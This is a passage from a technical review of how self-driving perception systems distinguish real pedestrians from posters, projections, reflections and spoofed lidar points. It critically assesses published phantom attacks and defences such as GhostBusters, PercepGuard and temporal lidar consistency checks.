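Karim and colleagues then tried a more careful method. A network estimates depth from one photograph. The software then predicts what a second camera, 63 mm to the side, should record if that depth is correct, and what it should record if the region is a flat panel. It chooses the prediction that better matches the second photograph, but gives no answer if the two predictions are too similar. On posters, it gave no answer in 82 percent of cases and was right in 67 percent of the rest, so it recognised only about one poster in eight.

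Every region in these photographs was a picture, a screen or a printed sheet, so the experiment could not measure how often the method misclassifies a solid object as flat. The only evidence on that comes from simulated scenes without screens or mirrors. The method gave an answer in 154 of the 164 scenes that it could in principle resolve, and every answer was correct. However, it was given the exact image position of each point, which no camera on a car provides.

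Allowing the method to give no answer still had a clear benefit. When Karim and colleagues used a detector to find the panels and substituted a plane for the network's depth in every region it marked, the depth became worse in 53 percent of cases. When they kept the network's depth wherever their method gave no answer, the depth became worse in 0.8 percent of cases.

### Parallax from the car's own movement

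A car with one camera can compare images taken at different moments to make use of parallax, the difference in how far near and far points shift in the image as the camera moves. The baseline is the distance the car travels between images, which can be much longer than the distance between two cameras on a roof.

In principle, the software can test whether a figure is flat by comparing the positions of its points in any two images. All points on a flat surface move according to a single projective transformation, a rule with eight parameters that the software can estimate from the points themselves. This holds even if the bus is moving. The points on a solid body, especially a walking one, do not fit any single transformation.

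However, driving forwards produces little parallax for points near the camera's line of sight. Two points on a body might coincide in the image, with one 0.25 m behind the other. If they are about 2 m to the side of the line of sight and 15 m ahead, they separate by 1.6 pixels after the car drives 5 m, which is about five times the disparity difference that the stereo pair in the example must detect at 15 m. If they are only 0.25 m to the side and at camera height, they separate by 0.2 pixels. Parallax is therefore weakest for the torso of a person directly in front of the car, who is in the greatest danger.

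It also takes time, since a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 0.36 seconds to cover 5 m. If a figure appears 20 m away and braking takes 14 m, the car has only about 0.43 seconds before it must brake.

Karim and colleagues tested camera movement on 135 pictures and screens in 44 real scenes. The camera typically moved about 0.2 m and turned about 22 degrees, which gave a distinctly different view of the pictures. Where the depicted surface differed enough from the flat one to matter, the method recognised the flat panel in 64 percent of cases and accepted the depicted scene as real in the rest. In a car, this kind of error causes needless braking but not a missed pedestrian.

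### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing light pulses, so its error does not grow with the square of the distance, as a stereo camera's does. The research sensor in *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) measures in 512 by 400 directions to a range of 105 m. It sorts the returning light into intervals of about one nanosecond, or 15 cm of distance, whether the target is 15 m or 100 m away. Software can locate the peak of a pulse more precisely than that by fitting a curve to several intervals.

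A lidar with pulses 0.2 degrees apart would land about 320 pulses on a man-sized rectangle at 15 m and about 160 at 21 m. If each measurement had an error of 3 cm, the lidar could easily detect 0.25 m of relief at both distances. Lidar is therefore the only one of these sensors that could plausibly tell the printed man from a real one before the car has to brake. The spacing and the error are assumptions, though, and a cheaper sensor with wider gaps between its rows might put only a few rows of points on the figure.

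### Depth from a single image

A network can also estimate depth from a single photograph, using cues it has learned from millions of images, such as shading, overlap and the usual sizes of things. This needs no extra hardware, but a good printed picture of a man contains the same cues as a real man. A flatness check based on such a network may therefore classify a flat print as three-dimensional.

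Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, compared different kinds of depth estimation on 617 real images of pictures, screens and paintings on walls and floors. They counted how many points had a disparity error of more than five pixels:

| Method | Points with an error above 5 pixels |
|---|---|
| Single image | 25 to 82 percent |
| Networks that combine several views | about 37 percent |
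| Stereo matching | 3 to 7 percent |

The lower values for single images come from networks whose overall scale the researchers had corrected with the true depth. The networks given several views had access to parallax but still estimated depth from what the picture showed. A check that uses parallax should therefore compare the movement of image points directly instead of leaving the comparison to a network that also uses appearance.

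These scores are not perfectly reliable, because Karim and colleagues, who used the same images, found that the reference depth for one group of screens was wrong by about three pixels. They rebuilt it and tested 12 single-image networks on the corrected data, counting a network as fooled if its error was larger inside the picture than outside. On average, 59 percent of posters fooled a network, and 48 percent fooled the best one.

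Stereo matching is less accurate on glass. In a second dataset, Yao and colleagues found errors above five pixels on 46 to 50 percent of points on transparent surfaces, compared with 8 to 11 percent elsewhere. Bus advertisements often extend over the windows, and posters in bus shelters hang behind glass.

The most useful result for checking a detector's output comes from *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025), which collected 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and large advertisements that seem to have depth, and ran single-image depth networks on both the whole photographs and close crops. All the networks predicted relief on flat surfaces. In one driving scene, a network correctly treated a patterned stretch of road as flat when it was given the whole image, but predicted large obstacles when it was given only the patterned part. Running the depth network only on the detector's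 box to save time would remove the surroundings in the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained one network to flatten such pictures, which reduced its false relief by 94 percent. To keep it from flattening real things, they mixed in ordinary street scenes, including photographs of 345 pedestrians, and penalised changes to depth outside the pictures. Without this penalty, the network flattened real objects too. Accuracy on a general depth test was 96 percent with the penalty, about one percentage point lower than in a version trained without the flattening. The tests don't show whether any real pedestrian came out flat, which is the most important result for judging whether the network could be used in a flatness check.

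### Cut-outs, mannequins and street paintings

A cardboard cut-out of the same man, standing on the road, passes the ground-contact check and, at 1.75 m, the size check. Only the flatness check can reject it, and at 21 m that check probably requires lidar. A method that infers the cut-out's position from its surroundings will fail, as Karim and colleagues found with monitors in front of a wall. Their software estimated each picture's plane from a narrow ring around the picture, so it placed the picture on the wall behind the monitor, and only 2.5 percent of its answers were correct.

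A mannequin in front of a shop passes both the ground-contact and depth checks because it stands on the ground and has the three-dimensional shape of a body. Geometry alone therefore cannot distinguish it from a person standing still.

Artists can paint a distorted figure on a road so that it appears upright from one viewpoint. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, the figure must appear shorter than 1.5 m, because anything taller would rise above the horizon, where there is no road to paint on. To look like a 1 m tall child standing 15 m away, the painting would have to stretch from 15 m to 45 m from the camera. It passes the size check, since its feet are on the road. But stereo depth reveals it easily, because the head is 30 m farther away than the feet, and the depth error is only 1.7 m even at 45 m.

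The size check can also detect the painting as the car approaches, because the painted child's calculated height increases. It is 1.13 m when the car has moved 5 m closer and 1.29 m after another 5 m. A real child's calculated height stays the same on a flat road. This test needs only one camera, though a change in pitch could produce a similar drift.

Rules that reject paintings on the road must not also reject people lying on it. A minimum height would reject a man who has fallen, because his body rises only about 0.25 m above the surface. Measured depth distinguishes him from a painting. A line of sight that meets the top of his body at 15 m would reach the road at 18 m if he were not there, and a stereo camera can easily detect that 3 m difference. The check should therefore test whether the figure's depth matches that of the road surface, not just whether the figure is flat or low.

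### Reflections

Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 m in front of a shop window that faces the car from 15 m away. Her reflection appears 3 m behind the glass, 18 m from the car. It has her full height, its feet meet the reflected pavement at ground level, and both stereo and parallax measure the same variation in depth as they would across a real body. The size and flatness checks therefore accept it. To identify it as a reflection, the system has to detect the glass and establish that the figure lies behind it.

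Karim and colleagues found that single-image networks placed the nearest surface behind the glass in 37 percent of 123 photographs of mirrors. In a separate test with a hand-held camera, their method identified a mirror in 88 percent of cases when the software could choose the most informative camera movement. It did so in only 33 percent of cases when the movement was random, and a car cannot choose its movement to examine a window.

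Lidar does not solve this problem. A pulse can bounce off glass, hit a real object and return by the same route, and the sensor then records a point where nothing exists. Ikeda and colleagues call these points ghosts, and note that they become more common as sensors become more sensitive. Their method uses the full time course of the returning light instead of only its peaks. They labelled 24,412 recordings from ten places with glass walls and façades, and trained a network to recognise ghost peaks. Removing those peaks reduced the false detections caused by ghosts about fifty-fold. Most commercial lidars do not give users this full signal, so the researchers had to read it from inside the device.

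### A person standing against the bus

The hardest case for the flatness check is a real man with his back against the side of the bus. His body reaches only about 0.25 m in front of the metal. At 21 m, the stereo camera in the example has a larger error than that, and a plane fitted to the whole box may lie along the side of the bus. The check could then reject him for the same reason it rejects the printed man beside him.

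The man against the bus passes the size check because he is standing on the road, and the adult on a ledge can pass the flatness check. This suggests rejecting a figure only if it fails both checks. That rule still rejects the life-size print, if the depth data is good enough. However, it accepts the cut-out, the smaller print and the print low on the bus, because each passes the size check.

Even this rule can remove a real person. A passenger in the doorway, 0.35 m above the road, is the person most likely to step down into it, but he appears 2.28 m tall and fails the size check. If the bus doors are closed behind him or the interior is dark, a noisy stereo measurement may make him look like part of the bus, so he fails the flatness check too.

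## The projected pedestrian and the GhostBusters detector

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla brake for a picture of a person projected onto an empty road. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.) A depth check should easily reject such a picture, because nothing solid stands where the camera finds a person. The team, based mainly at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, uses the word "phantom" for a depthless image, projected or shown on a screen, that a driving system mistakes for a real object. The team described the work again in *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023), an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM.

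With local authorities' permission, the researchers closed a road, projected a human figure onto it, and drove a Tesla Model X towards the figure with the cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed a pedestrian, and the car automatically braked to 14 mph. According to the newsletter article *Phantom Menace*, the figure was Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. The researchers describe a single demonstration and give no count of repeated runs, so it shows that the car could make this mistake but not how often it would.

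Some retellings are more dramatic. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, which Ben-Gurion University reposted from WIRED, describes the Tesla stopping for a pedestrian who appeared for a fraction of a second. In the researchers' later account, the car only slowed by 4 mph, and the brief images were of road signs.

For those tests, they projected a stop sign onto a white screen two metres in front of the car for between one frame and one second. The Tesla recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. The researchers then hid a half-second stop sign in a McDonald's advertisement on a 42-inch television, and a Tesla with newer hardware stopped for it. A rule that ignored detections shorter than half a second would have filtered out the briefest of these signs, but not a steady projection like the pedestrian. It would also have let a car at 50 km/h travel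 another 7 metres before braking for a real person.

### Why the radar did not overrule the camera

The Model X had cameras, a forward radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Ultrasonic sensors are mainly for parking and reach only a few metres, so only the radar could have given a reading that conflicted with the camera's in time.

Radar detects people poorly. Elon Musk wrote in a 2016 blog post, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk upgrades radar steering for Tesla*, that people look partially translucent to radar, while the concave bottom of a discarded soda can may look like a large obstacle. A missing radar echo is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is there, and a rule that discarded every detected pedestrian without an echo would remove real people as well as projections.

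Tesla planned at the time to let its cars brake without agreement between radar and camera. According to Carsales, the cars would first record where radar detected stationary objects, such as bridges and signs, and compare this with what drivers did. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, a car would brake mildly on radar alone, even if the camera had detected nothing. A system that can brake on either sensor alone will miss fewer real obstacles, but it will also brake in response to errors from either one.

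In the experiment, the car displayed a pedestrian and braked although no solid figure was present. Without the car's internal data, the reason can only be inferred. On the project's web page, Nassi and colleagues write that the cause is "probably" a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car responds to a visual obstacle that its other sensors have not detected. That is plausible, but it is equally possible that the software did not use radar to confirm pedestrians, or that the radar picked up an echo from something else nearby.

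A year later, in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) dropped the caution and stated as a finding that the Tesla treats the phantom as real when its camera and depth sensors disagree. That paper's test used the stop sign on the television, which supports the claim less well than the projected pedestrian does. The television was a solid object, and a real stop sign is about as flat as a picture of one, so it is unclear why the depth sensors would have disagreed with the camera.

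Tesla has since removed the possibility of such a disagreement from many of its cars by dropping radar. It announced the change in 2021 for Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States (IEEE Spectrum, *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*). Electrek (2025) quotes Musk defending the decision by asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports the opposite view from a Waymo executive, who considers lidar and radar important to safety under all conditions. A car without radar avoids conflicts between radar and cameras, but it has to identify a projection from camera images alone.

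### Four cues and five networks

GhostBusters, the countermeasure that Nassi and colleagues propose, runs after the detector, uses only the camera, and classifies each detected object as real or phantom. The researchers say on their web page that phantoms are not a bug that a programmer can fix with an "if" statement, because the fault lies in what detectors learn. But their remedy still starts with criteria that people chose. They compared hundreds of phantoms with images of real objects by eye and listed seven differences: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, lighting and depth. They built tests for the last four.

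When the detector marks a road sign, the software cuts out the sign and its surroundings and prepares a different input for each of four small neural networks.

| Network | Input | What can give a projection away |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign itself masked | A place where signs do not stand, such as the middle of the road |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves visible through the sign |
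| Light | The highest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel | Unusually strong or uneven light |
| Depth | Optical flow, the shift of each point between video frames | A sign and background that shift together |

The depth network depends on parallax. The software turns the optical flow into an image whose colour shows the direction of movement and whose intensity shows its speed. The network learns which patterns come from real scenes.

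A fifth network combines the results. It learns which signs to reject from the other four networks' embeddings together, rather than by counting votes. An embedding is a list of numbers from a network's inner layer, and it holds more detail than a verdict of "real" or "phantom". The researchers chose this design, which they call a committee of experts, because a single network tends to rely on whichever difference is most obvious in its training images. At night that would be brightness, and the network might then fail on a phantom of ordinary brightness.

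GhostBusters is therefore partly hand-designed and partly learned. Engineers chose to check light and depth, but training set the limits, such as how bright an object can be before the detector rejects it. Anyone can read a hand-written height limit of 2.1 m, work out which real people it excludes, and change it. In GhostBusters, the limits are spread over about a million learned parameters, so the only way to find out which real objects it rejects is to test it on many of them.

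The module is small enough to run in a car. On a desktop graphics card, it took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign. The researchers measured this on batches of 500 signs, which use the card most efficiently, so a single sign might take longer. Even several times 1.2 milliseconds would be negligible compared with braking time.

### What the test results mean

The researchers collected images of real signs by driving around city streets at night with a dashboard camera, and images of phantoms by driving past signs projected onto nine different surfaces. A traffic-sign detector found and cropped the signs in both sets. They used 20,432 of the cropped images for training and 5,108 for testing. The context network used a separate set of 20,658 road images with the centre masked, only some of which had a sign behind the mask.

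Nassi and colleagues report that GhostBusters had a true positive rate of 0.994 at a false positive rate of zero. A "positive" here is a phantom, so the detector caught 99.4 percent of the phantoms in the test without rejecting any real sign. The researchers say the false positive rate must be very low because a car detects millions of objects, nearly all of them real, which only makes sense if a false positive is a real sign that GhostBusters rejects. For a driver, that error is a missed sign, which in pedestrian detection would be called a false negative, the dangerous kind of error.

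A single network with the same task caught 97.6 percent of phantoms, also without rejecting a real sign, so the committee cut the share missed from 2.4 to 0.6 percent. *Phantom Menace* reports that an earlier version without a depth network also caught 97.6 percent of phantoms but rejected 2 percent of real objects. Rejecting that many real objects would rule it out as a veto. According to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020), the team said that nobody had yet encountered a phantom attack outside experiments. If phantoms are that rare, practically everything such a check rejects on an ordinary drive is real.

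The false positive rate of zero is also partly a result of the researchers' choice of threshold, which they adjusted until the rate reached zero. They measured it on a limited number of signs. If a check makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 percent confidence. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, this would only rule out error rates above about one in 1,700. In the earlier example, where a missed pedestrian counted as much as a hundred needless stops, a check had to reject fewer than one real person in 5,300. Demonstrating that would take about 16,000 independent images of real people without an error. Successive video frames of the same sign are far from independent, so the actual evidence is even weaker.

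The researchers also tested the four networks individually and in every group of three. With a few exceptions, results improved as the committee grew, and all four together did best. For 90 percent of the images, at least one network disagreed with the others. If that means they classified the same image differently, then at least one was wrong on each of those images, and the four networks had an average error rate of at least 22 percent. The disagreement doesn't hurt the committee, because the fifth network learns when to rely on each cue. But it suggests that an engineer who used one cue alone as a veto could get far worse results than 0.994.

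### Two figures for the remaining attacks

In the 2023 article, phantoms fooled seven sign detectors in 81.2 to 99.7 percent of cases without GhostBusters. The article puts the success rate with GhostBusters at 0.01 percent in one passage and under 1 percent on average in another.

The larger figure, under 1 percent, agrees with the other results. If GhostBusters misses 0.6 percent of phantoms, and the detectors would have accepted 81.2 to 99.7 percent of those, then 0.5 to 0.6 percent get through. The smaller figure, 0.01 percent, may come from the other threshold tested, the default of 0.5, at which GhostBusters could catch more phantoms but also reject some real signs. But a single miss among 5,108 test images would be 0.02 percent. The figure could be an average over several detectors, most of which let nothing through, or a fraction of 0.01 (1 percent) with a percent sign added by mistake.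 "Under 1 percent" is the safer figure to use.

### Surfaces the networks had already seen

Both figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers trained the networks on 80 percent of their images and tested them on the rest, and they report no test on a surface left out of training. The networks could therefore have learned what a projection looks like on those nine surfaces in particular.

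*mToFNet* (2022) addresses the related problem of telling real objects from photographs of screens. Screens leave faint interference patterns in a photograph, but these differ from one screen to the next, so networks that learn the patterns of the screens in their training set fail on other screens. The paper adds depth measurements from a time-of-flight sensor, which times reflected light as lidar does.

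The researchers suggest that others collect more data with the projector mounted on the roof of the car, since the phantom then stays in a fixed position in the image and is easy to label. But a depth network could learn to recognise such a phantom solely by its lack of movement in the image while the street moves past. Posters and stationary projections would not share this property.

### From road signs at night to people in daylight

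The main limit of GhostBusters is that Nassi and colleagues trained and tested it on road signs. They published no results for it on pedestrians, real or projected, although the projected pedestrian was their most striking demonstration. Applying it to the actors on the side of a bus would also mean moving from night to day and from projections to prints. Some of the four cues should still work much better than others after these changes.

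Light is the least likely of these cues to help. A projection adds light to a surface, so at night it can look brighter than a real sign. A printed picture of an actor only reflects daylight, as a real person does. The cue could still work on video screens and on backlit bus-stop posters after dark, but it would have to do so without rejecting real pedestrians lit by a car's headlights.

The surface cue also becomes much less useful. Advertisers print on smooth material so that textures such as brick don't show through the picture. The print has a fine texture of ink dots, but a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels can't resolve them on a bus 15 m away, where each pixel covers 15 mm. Window frames and door seams that cut across a figure are large enough to see, and a network could learn to detect them if its training data included such prints.

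Depth might work better on people than on signs. The researchers acknowledge that signs are the hard case, since a real sign is flat too. How much depth helps depends on where the picture is. The camera from the bus example is 1.5 m above the road. If it records 30 frames a second on a car travelling at 18 mph, a point 1 m above the ground on a real man 10 m ahead appears 50 pixels below the horizon and shifts by about 1.4 pixels per frame. If the man is only a projection on the road, that same pixel shows a patch of asphalt 30 m away and shifts by less than half a pixel. Optical flow can detect a difference of that size, although camera shake will blur it.

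An upright print 10 m away shifts by the same 1.4 pixels as the real man. The small differences in depth across a real body change this shift by only a few hundredths of a pixel, so the depth network would have to use the surroundings to tell the two apart. The side of the bus moves together with the print, whereas a shop front well behind a real pedestrian moves less than he does. A man leaning against the bus would look like a print by this test, as he does in a noisy stereo measurement.

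Context is the most promising cue for bus advertisements, because the windows and wheels around a printed man are visible by day and at any distance where the detector can find him. But the method for training the context network would not transfer from signs to pedestrians. The researchers could use random stretches of road as negative examples because a place without a sign is usually one where a sign doesn't belong. At an empty pedestrian crossing, however, a person may appear a second later. With the person masked out, a picture of a crossing in use can look just like a picture of an empty one, so a network trained to accept the first and reject the second would learn noise or, worse, learn to reject people in places where it had seen few of them.

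A pedestrian version would therefore need new data showing real and printed people by day and night and, most importantly, real people in situations where they resemble prints. Collecting this data would take much more work than projecting images onto nine surfaces, but the architecture would not have to change.

### Attackers who know the cues

In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows about GhostBusters tries to design a phantom that passes it. The researchers tested the defence against eight standard algorithms that alter an image so that a network misclassifies it. All eight assume that the attacker knows the network's internal values. Against these attacks, the committee's accuracy was on average more than 50 percent better than that of any of the four networks alone.

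They explain that the cues conflict for the attacker. Projecting onto a smooth wall avoids suspicious textures, but road signs rarely appear on walls. The car's headlights wash out the image's details, and brightening the image to compensate makes its light more unusual. The attacker can also do little about depth, since he controls the colours he projects but not the shape of the surface.

For projections, the physical argument is more convincing than the numbers. The researchers compare each network's accuracy alone with its accuracy as part of the committee. This comparison does not show how the defence would fare against an attack designed to defeat all five networks together. The researchers also do not report projecting the altered signs onto a real surface. The physical argument does not extend to print, because someone ordering a poster can choose a smooth surface, natural colours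 and a sensible place all at once.

### Objections and later tests

Both manufacturers dismissed the findings. Mobileye's add-on camera had accepted a projected speed-limit sign, and *Phantom Menace* quotes the company as answering that its system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function in the car. That is a fair objection to the stop-sign results, but it has little force against the projected pedestrian, because the car is unlikely to have needed a sign-recognition function to detect a person.

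*How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, describes most of the Tesla's reactions as reasonable for a system with an attentive driver. Slowing by 4 mph for something that looks like a man lying or standing in the road is a mild response, and a human driver might do the same. This defence is weaker if the car has no driver or the driver isn't watching.

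Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, raised a more basic objection in the WIRED article. Lidar measures distance, so changing the picture on a billboard doesn't affect it, and he said the attacks would have failed against most truly autonomous cars. The researchers had not tested any car with lidar. Ben Nassi replied that a system that ignores whatever its other sensors fail to confirm will probably have some accidents: "Mitigating phantoms comes with a price." Miller held that cars with lidar had already solved this problem. He is surely right about a bare projection on a road, where lidar would measure only asphalt. But Nassi's point applies to any sensor that sometimes fails to detect a real person, and how often that happens has to be measured.

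Attackers can deceive lidar too. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) falsified camera and lidar data together so that both showed a pedestrian in the same place. The system detected the false pedestrian with an average confidence of 0.56, compared with 0.83 for a real car in one of the scenes. This attack takes far more skill than pointing a projector at a road, but it shows that checking whether two sensors agree can fail when an attacker can falsify the data from both.

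*MirrorGuard* (2026) deals with mirrors that make lidar detect a vehicle where there is none. Its defence isn't trained on data and uses the same fixed values everywhere, so it is closer to a hand-written check than GhostBusters is. On nine real recordings, it removed 96.3 percent of the false vehicle's lidar points and kept 99.99 percent of 22.9 million other points. Learned defences, trained on simulated scenes, removed far more genuine points than false ones from the same recordings. The fixed rules clearly worked better in new surroundings than the trained networks did, but these results concern vehicles and individual lidar points, so they can't be compared with GhostBusters' 0.994.

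The camera attack has had only partial follow-ups. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) projected false lane markings onto a track and reports large steering errors, with almost no change in processing time that might have revealed the attack. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study in which many commercial sign recognition systems kept a sign in memory after detecting it. This makes real signs harder to hide, but it could presumably also make a car keep responding to a half-second phantom after the image has gone. No independent group seems to have repeated the projected-pedestrian test on a newer car.

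Nassi's group moved from projected images to printed ones in *bAdvertisement*, whose suggested remedies include lidar and coded traffic signs but not GhostBusters. *bAdvertisement* also plays down the case of a person pictured on a bus advertisement, on the grounds that a car would slow down for the bus just as it would for a pedestrian. This is true when the bus is directly ahead, but a car could otherwise pass a bus in the next lane without slowing down.

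## Motion checks: PercepGuard and later tests

Motion checks need no depth sensor, and they work on smooth prints in daylight as well as on projections at night. But they take time because they have to follow a figure over several frames.

The simplest motion check is the tracker itself. Objects at different distances sometimes line up by chance and look like a person, such as a lamp post in front of a distant hedge. As the car moves, parallax separates them and they no longer look like a person, so a tracker that accepts only lasting detections will reject them. Braun and colleagues cite a 2009 survey by Enzweiler and Gavrila in which tracking removed up to 37 percent of false positives.

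Posters pass this filter because a flat print still looks like a person as the car moves. Suppose 20 of 100 false positives are pictures, and tracking removes 37 of the other 80. Pictures then make up 20 of the remaining 63, or nearly a third.

Using several frames to confirm a pedestrian is an old idea in driver assistance. In 2004, Shashua, Gdalyahu and Hayun described a single-camera system that classified each candidate in one frame, then checked cues such as gait and parallax over several more before approving it.

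### Does it move like a person?

In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) present PercepGuard, a system that checks whether an object moves like the class the detector assigned it. They designed it to catch attacks that make a detector mistake a car for a person, such as by putting a screen on the back of the car. A driverless car behind it might then brake hard on a motorway. An advertisement on a bus can cause the same mistake by accident.

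PercepGuard uses the tracker's output and not the image's pixels. For each frame, it takes the horizontal and vertical position of the centre of the object's box, along with the box's height and width. It passes these four numbers to an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. After each frame, the network estimates whether the object is a person, a car or something else. If this estimate differs from the detector's label after a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

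The hand-written parts are the rule that the two classes must agree and the minimum number of frames. Everything about how people and cars move comes from training. An engineer can't look up the speed above which the network stops classifying something as a person, because the network contains no such number.

Some of the cues the network can learn are visible in the training videos. A person's box is usually taller and narrower than a car's. People on the pavement drift towards the edge of the image as the camera approaches, while a car in the same lane stays near the centre. In American recordings, pedestrians also appear more often on the right, so Man and colleagues warn against training the system in America and using it in Britain.

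These patterns may make the check less reliable for people in the car's path, who are in the most danger. A man standing in the lane ahead also stays near the centre of the image, where most objects in the training data were vehicles. His box grows as the car approaches, but so does a stopped vehicle's, so the main difference between them is the shape of the box. The researchers give no separate error rate for people in the car's path, or for pedestrians in general.

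### One false alarm in twenty

Man and colleagues trained and tested PercepGuard on about 5,000 tracked bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks from BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos. When nobody was attacking the detector, PercepGuard inferred the right class from an object's track 95 percent of the time, so it raised a false alarm for one object in twenty.

If that rate holds for pedestrians, it is far too high for a veto. In the earlier example of 1,000 real pedestrians and 20 depictions, PercepGuard would reject 50 real people and at most 20 pictures. The limit in that example was one real person rejected in 5,300, and PercepGuard's rate would be more than 250 times that. Man and colleagues recommend that an alarm go to the car's planning software as a warning rather than make the car ignore the object.

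Its speed is also uncertain. Accuracy stopped improving after four or five frames, which the researchers equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos had only five frames a second, so five frames spanned 0.8 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 1.1 metres in 0.8 seconds, but only about 0.2 metres in 0.17 seconds. Five frames from a faster camera may therefore show too little movement for the network to work.

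### When the attacker also shapes the box

In the attack tests, the researchers altered a patch of the video so that the detector labeled a car as a person. PercepGuard caught nearly every attack when the attacker didn't know about it. In an adaptive attack, the patch also had to change the car's bounding box so that its track resembled a person's.

| Data and attack | Attacks detected | False alarms without attack |
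|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, attacker unaware of PercepGuard | 99.6 to 100 percent | 5 percent |
| BDD100K, adaptive attack | 86 to 99 percent, depending on patch size | 5 percent |
| BDD100K, adaptive attack on over half the image | 42 percent | 5 percent |
| Simulation with speed data, adaptive attack on the camera | 99 percent | about 8 percent |
| Simulation with speed data, adaptive attack on camera and speed sensor | 85 percent | about 8 percent |

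The paper's abstract reports both the 5 percent false alarm rate and the 99 percent detection rate for adaptive attacks, but these figures come from different data. The 99 percent comes from a driving simulator, where PercepGuard also received the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. False alarms were more common there. When the researchers trained the basic version in the simulator and tested it on real videos, false alarms rose to 17 percent.

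The car's own speed matters because boxes only show relative movement. If two cars follow each other at 30 mph, the one in front hardly moves in the image. A person's box would move in much the same way when seen from a stationary car, so the attacker only has to make the box tall and narrow. If the network is also given its own car's speed, it can infer that the object ahead is moving at about 30 mph. Adding relative speed helped less, since the network can already infer it from the growth of the box.

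### Pictures of people on a truck

Man and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a bus advertisement, using ordinary photographs. They mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck, displayed pictures of people, and filmed the screen from a car driving behind. They filmed in a parking garage by day and night, but on a campus street only at night, because sunlight made the screen too faint to see. In other runs, they projected the pictures onto the truck from the car behind.

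The detector marked a person in 63 percent of the runs with the monitor, and PercepGuard caught 10 of those 12 cases, or 83 percent. In the two it missed, the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed. With the projector, the detector marked a person in 59 percent of runs, and PercepGuard caught every case.

This is good evidence that motion can expose a picture on a moving vehicle, though the numbers are small. The road experiment also did not measure how often PercepGuard would have rejected real pedestrians along the same routes. The researchers compared PercepGuard with NIC, an earlier defence that looks for unusual activity inside a neural network. NIC could not detect ordinary pictures because they lack the computed noise it looks for.

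*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which describes a competing defence, reports a less favourable test of PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which a detector was made to mistake cars for people. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.781 out of a possible 1. Its own published rates for attackers unaware of the defence would give about 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacked and normal sequences. The comparison is rough because the score depends on that balance and a rival team set up the attacks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the original results don't fully carry over.

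### Lidar objects without a past

Motion can also expose fake objects that appear suddenly. An attacker can fire laser pulses at a lidar to make it record points where nothing exists, and a detector may classify them as a car or a person. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) proposes a check called 3D-TC2, which compares each detection with predictions from previous frames.

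MotionNet, a learned model, uses the preceding 20 lidar frames to predict the current one as a map seen from above. It labels each cell of the map as vehicle, pedestrian, bike, background or other. The software then lays the detector's boxes over the map and marks a detected car as a possible fake if most of the cells inside its box have a different label. As in PercepGuard, the final rule is hand-written but relies on a learned expectation.

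You and colleagues added a fake object about 8 m ahead of the vehicle in each of 362 frames from real drives, and tried the check with two detectors:

| Fake object | Detected as fake | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98 to 99 percent | about 92 percent |
| Pedestrian | 47 to 57 percent | 77 percent |
| Cyclist | 46 to 95 percent | 94 to 97 percent |

The researchers describe recall as a measure of how well the check identifies both fake and genuine objects. For cars, recall is lower than the detection rate, which suggests the check misjudged genuine cars more often than fake ones.

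Results were much worse for pedestrians, and roughly half of the fakes passed. You and colleagues attribute this to MotionNet, which classifies pedestrians correctly only about 77 percent of the time, and call for other strategies for smaller objects. The check also requires a majority of the cells inside a box to have the matching label, and in ordinary scenes only 53 to 58 percent of the cells inside pedestrian boxes did. A slightly worse prediction would make the check treat a real person as a suspected fake. People's movements are also harder to predict than cars' movements because, as Braun and colleagues note, people change them abruptly.

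All the fakes in this test lasted for a single frame. The researchers left for later work attacks using objects that stay in view, which soon build up a history across frames. The check might therefore help against an image that flashes up briefly, but it may not help against a poster, which stays in view.

A child who runs out from behind a parked van has no tracking history either, and software can lose a history it had recorded, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. A rule that flags anyone who appears suddenly as a possible picture would flag this child just when the car most needs to brake.

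### Disguised boats

A bus advertisement isn't designed to pass a motion check. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tests motion checks against attackers who choose both how their uncrewed boats look and how they move. The boats are disguised as fishing boats, sailing boats or pleasure craft. A camera on shore classifies each approaching boat, radar measures its movement, and the check compares that movement with how a boat of that class would move.

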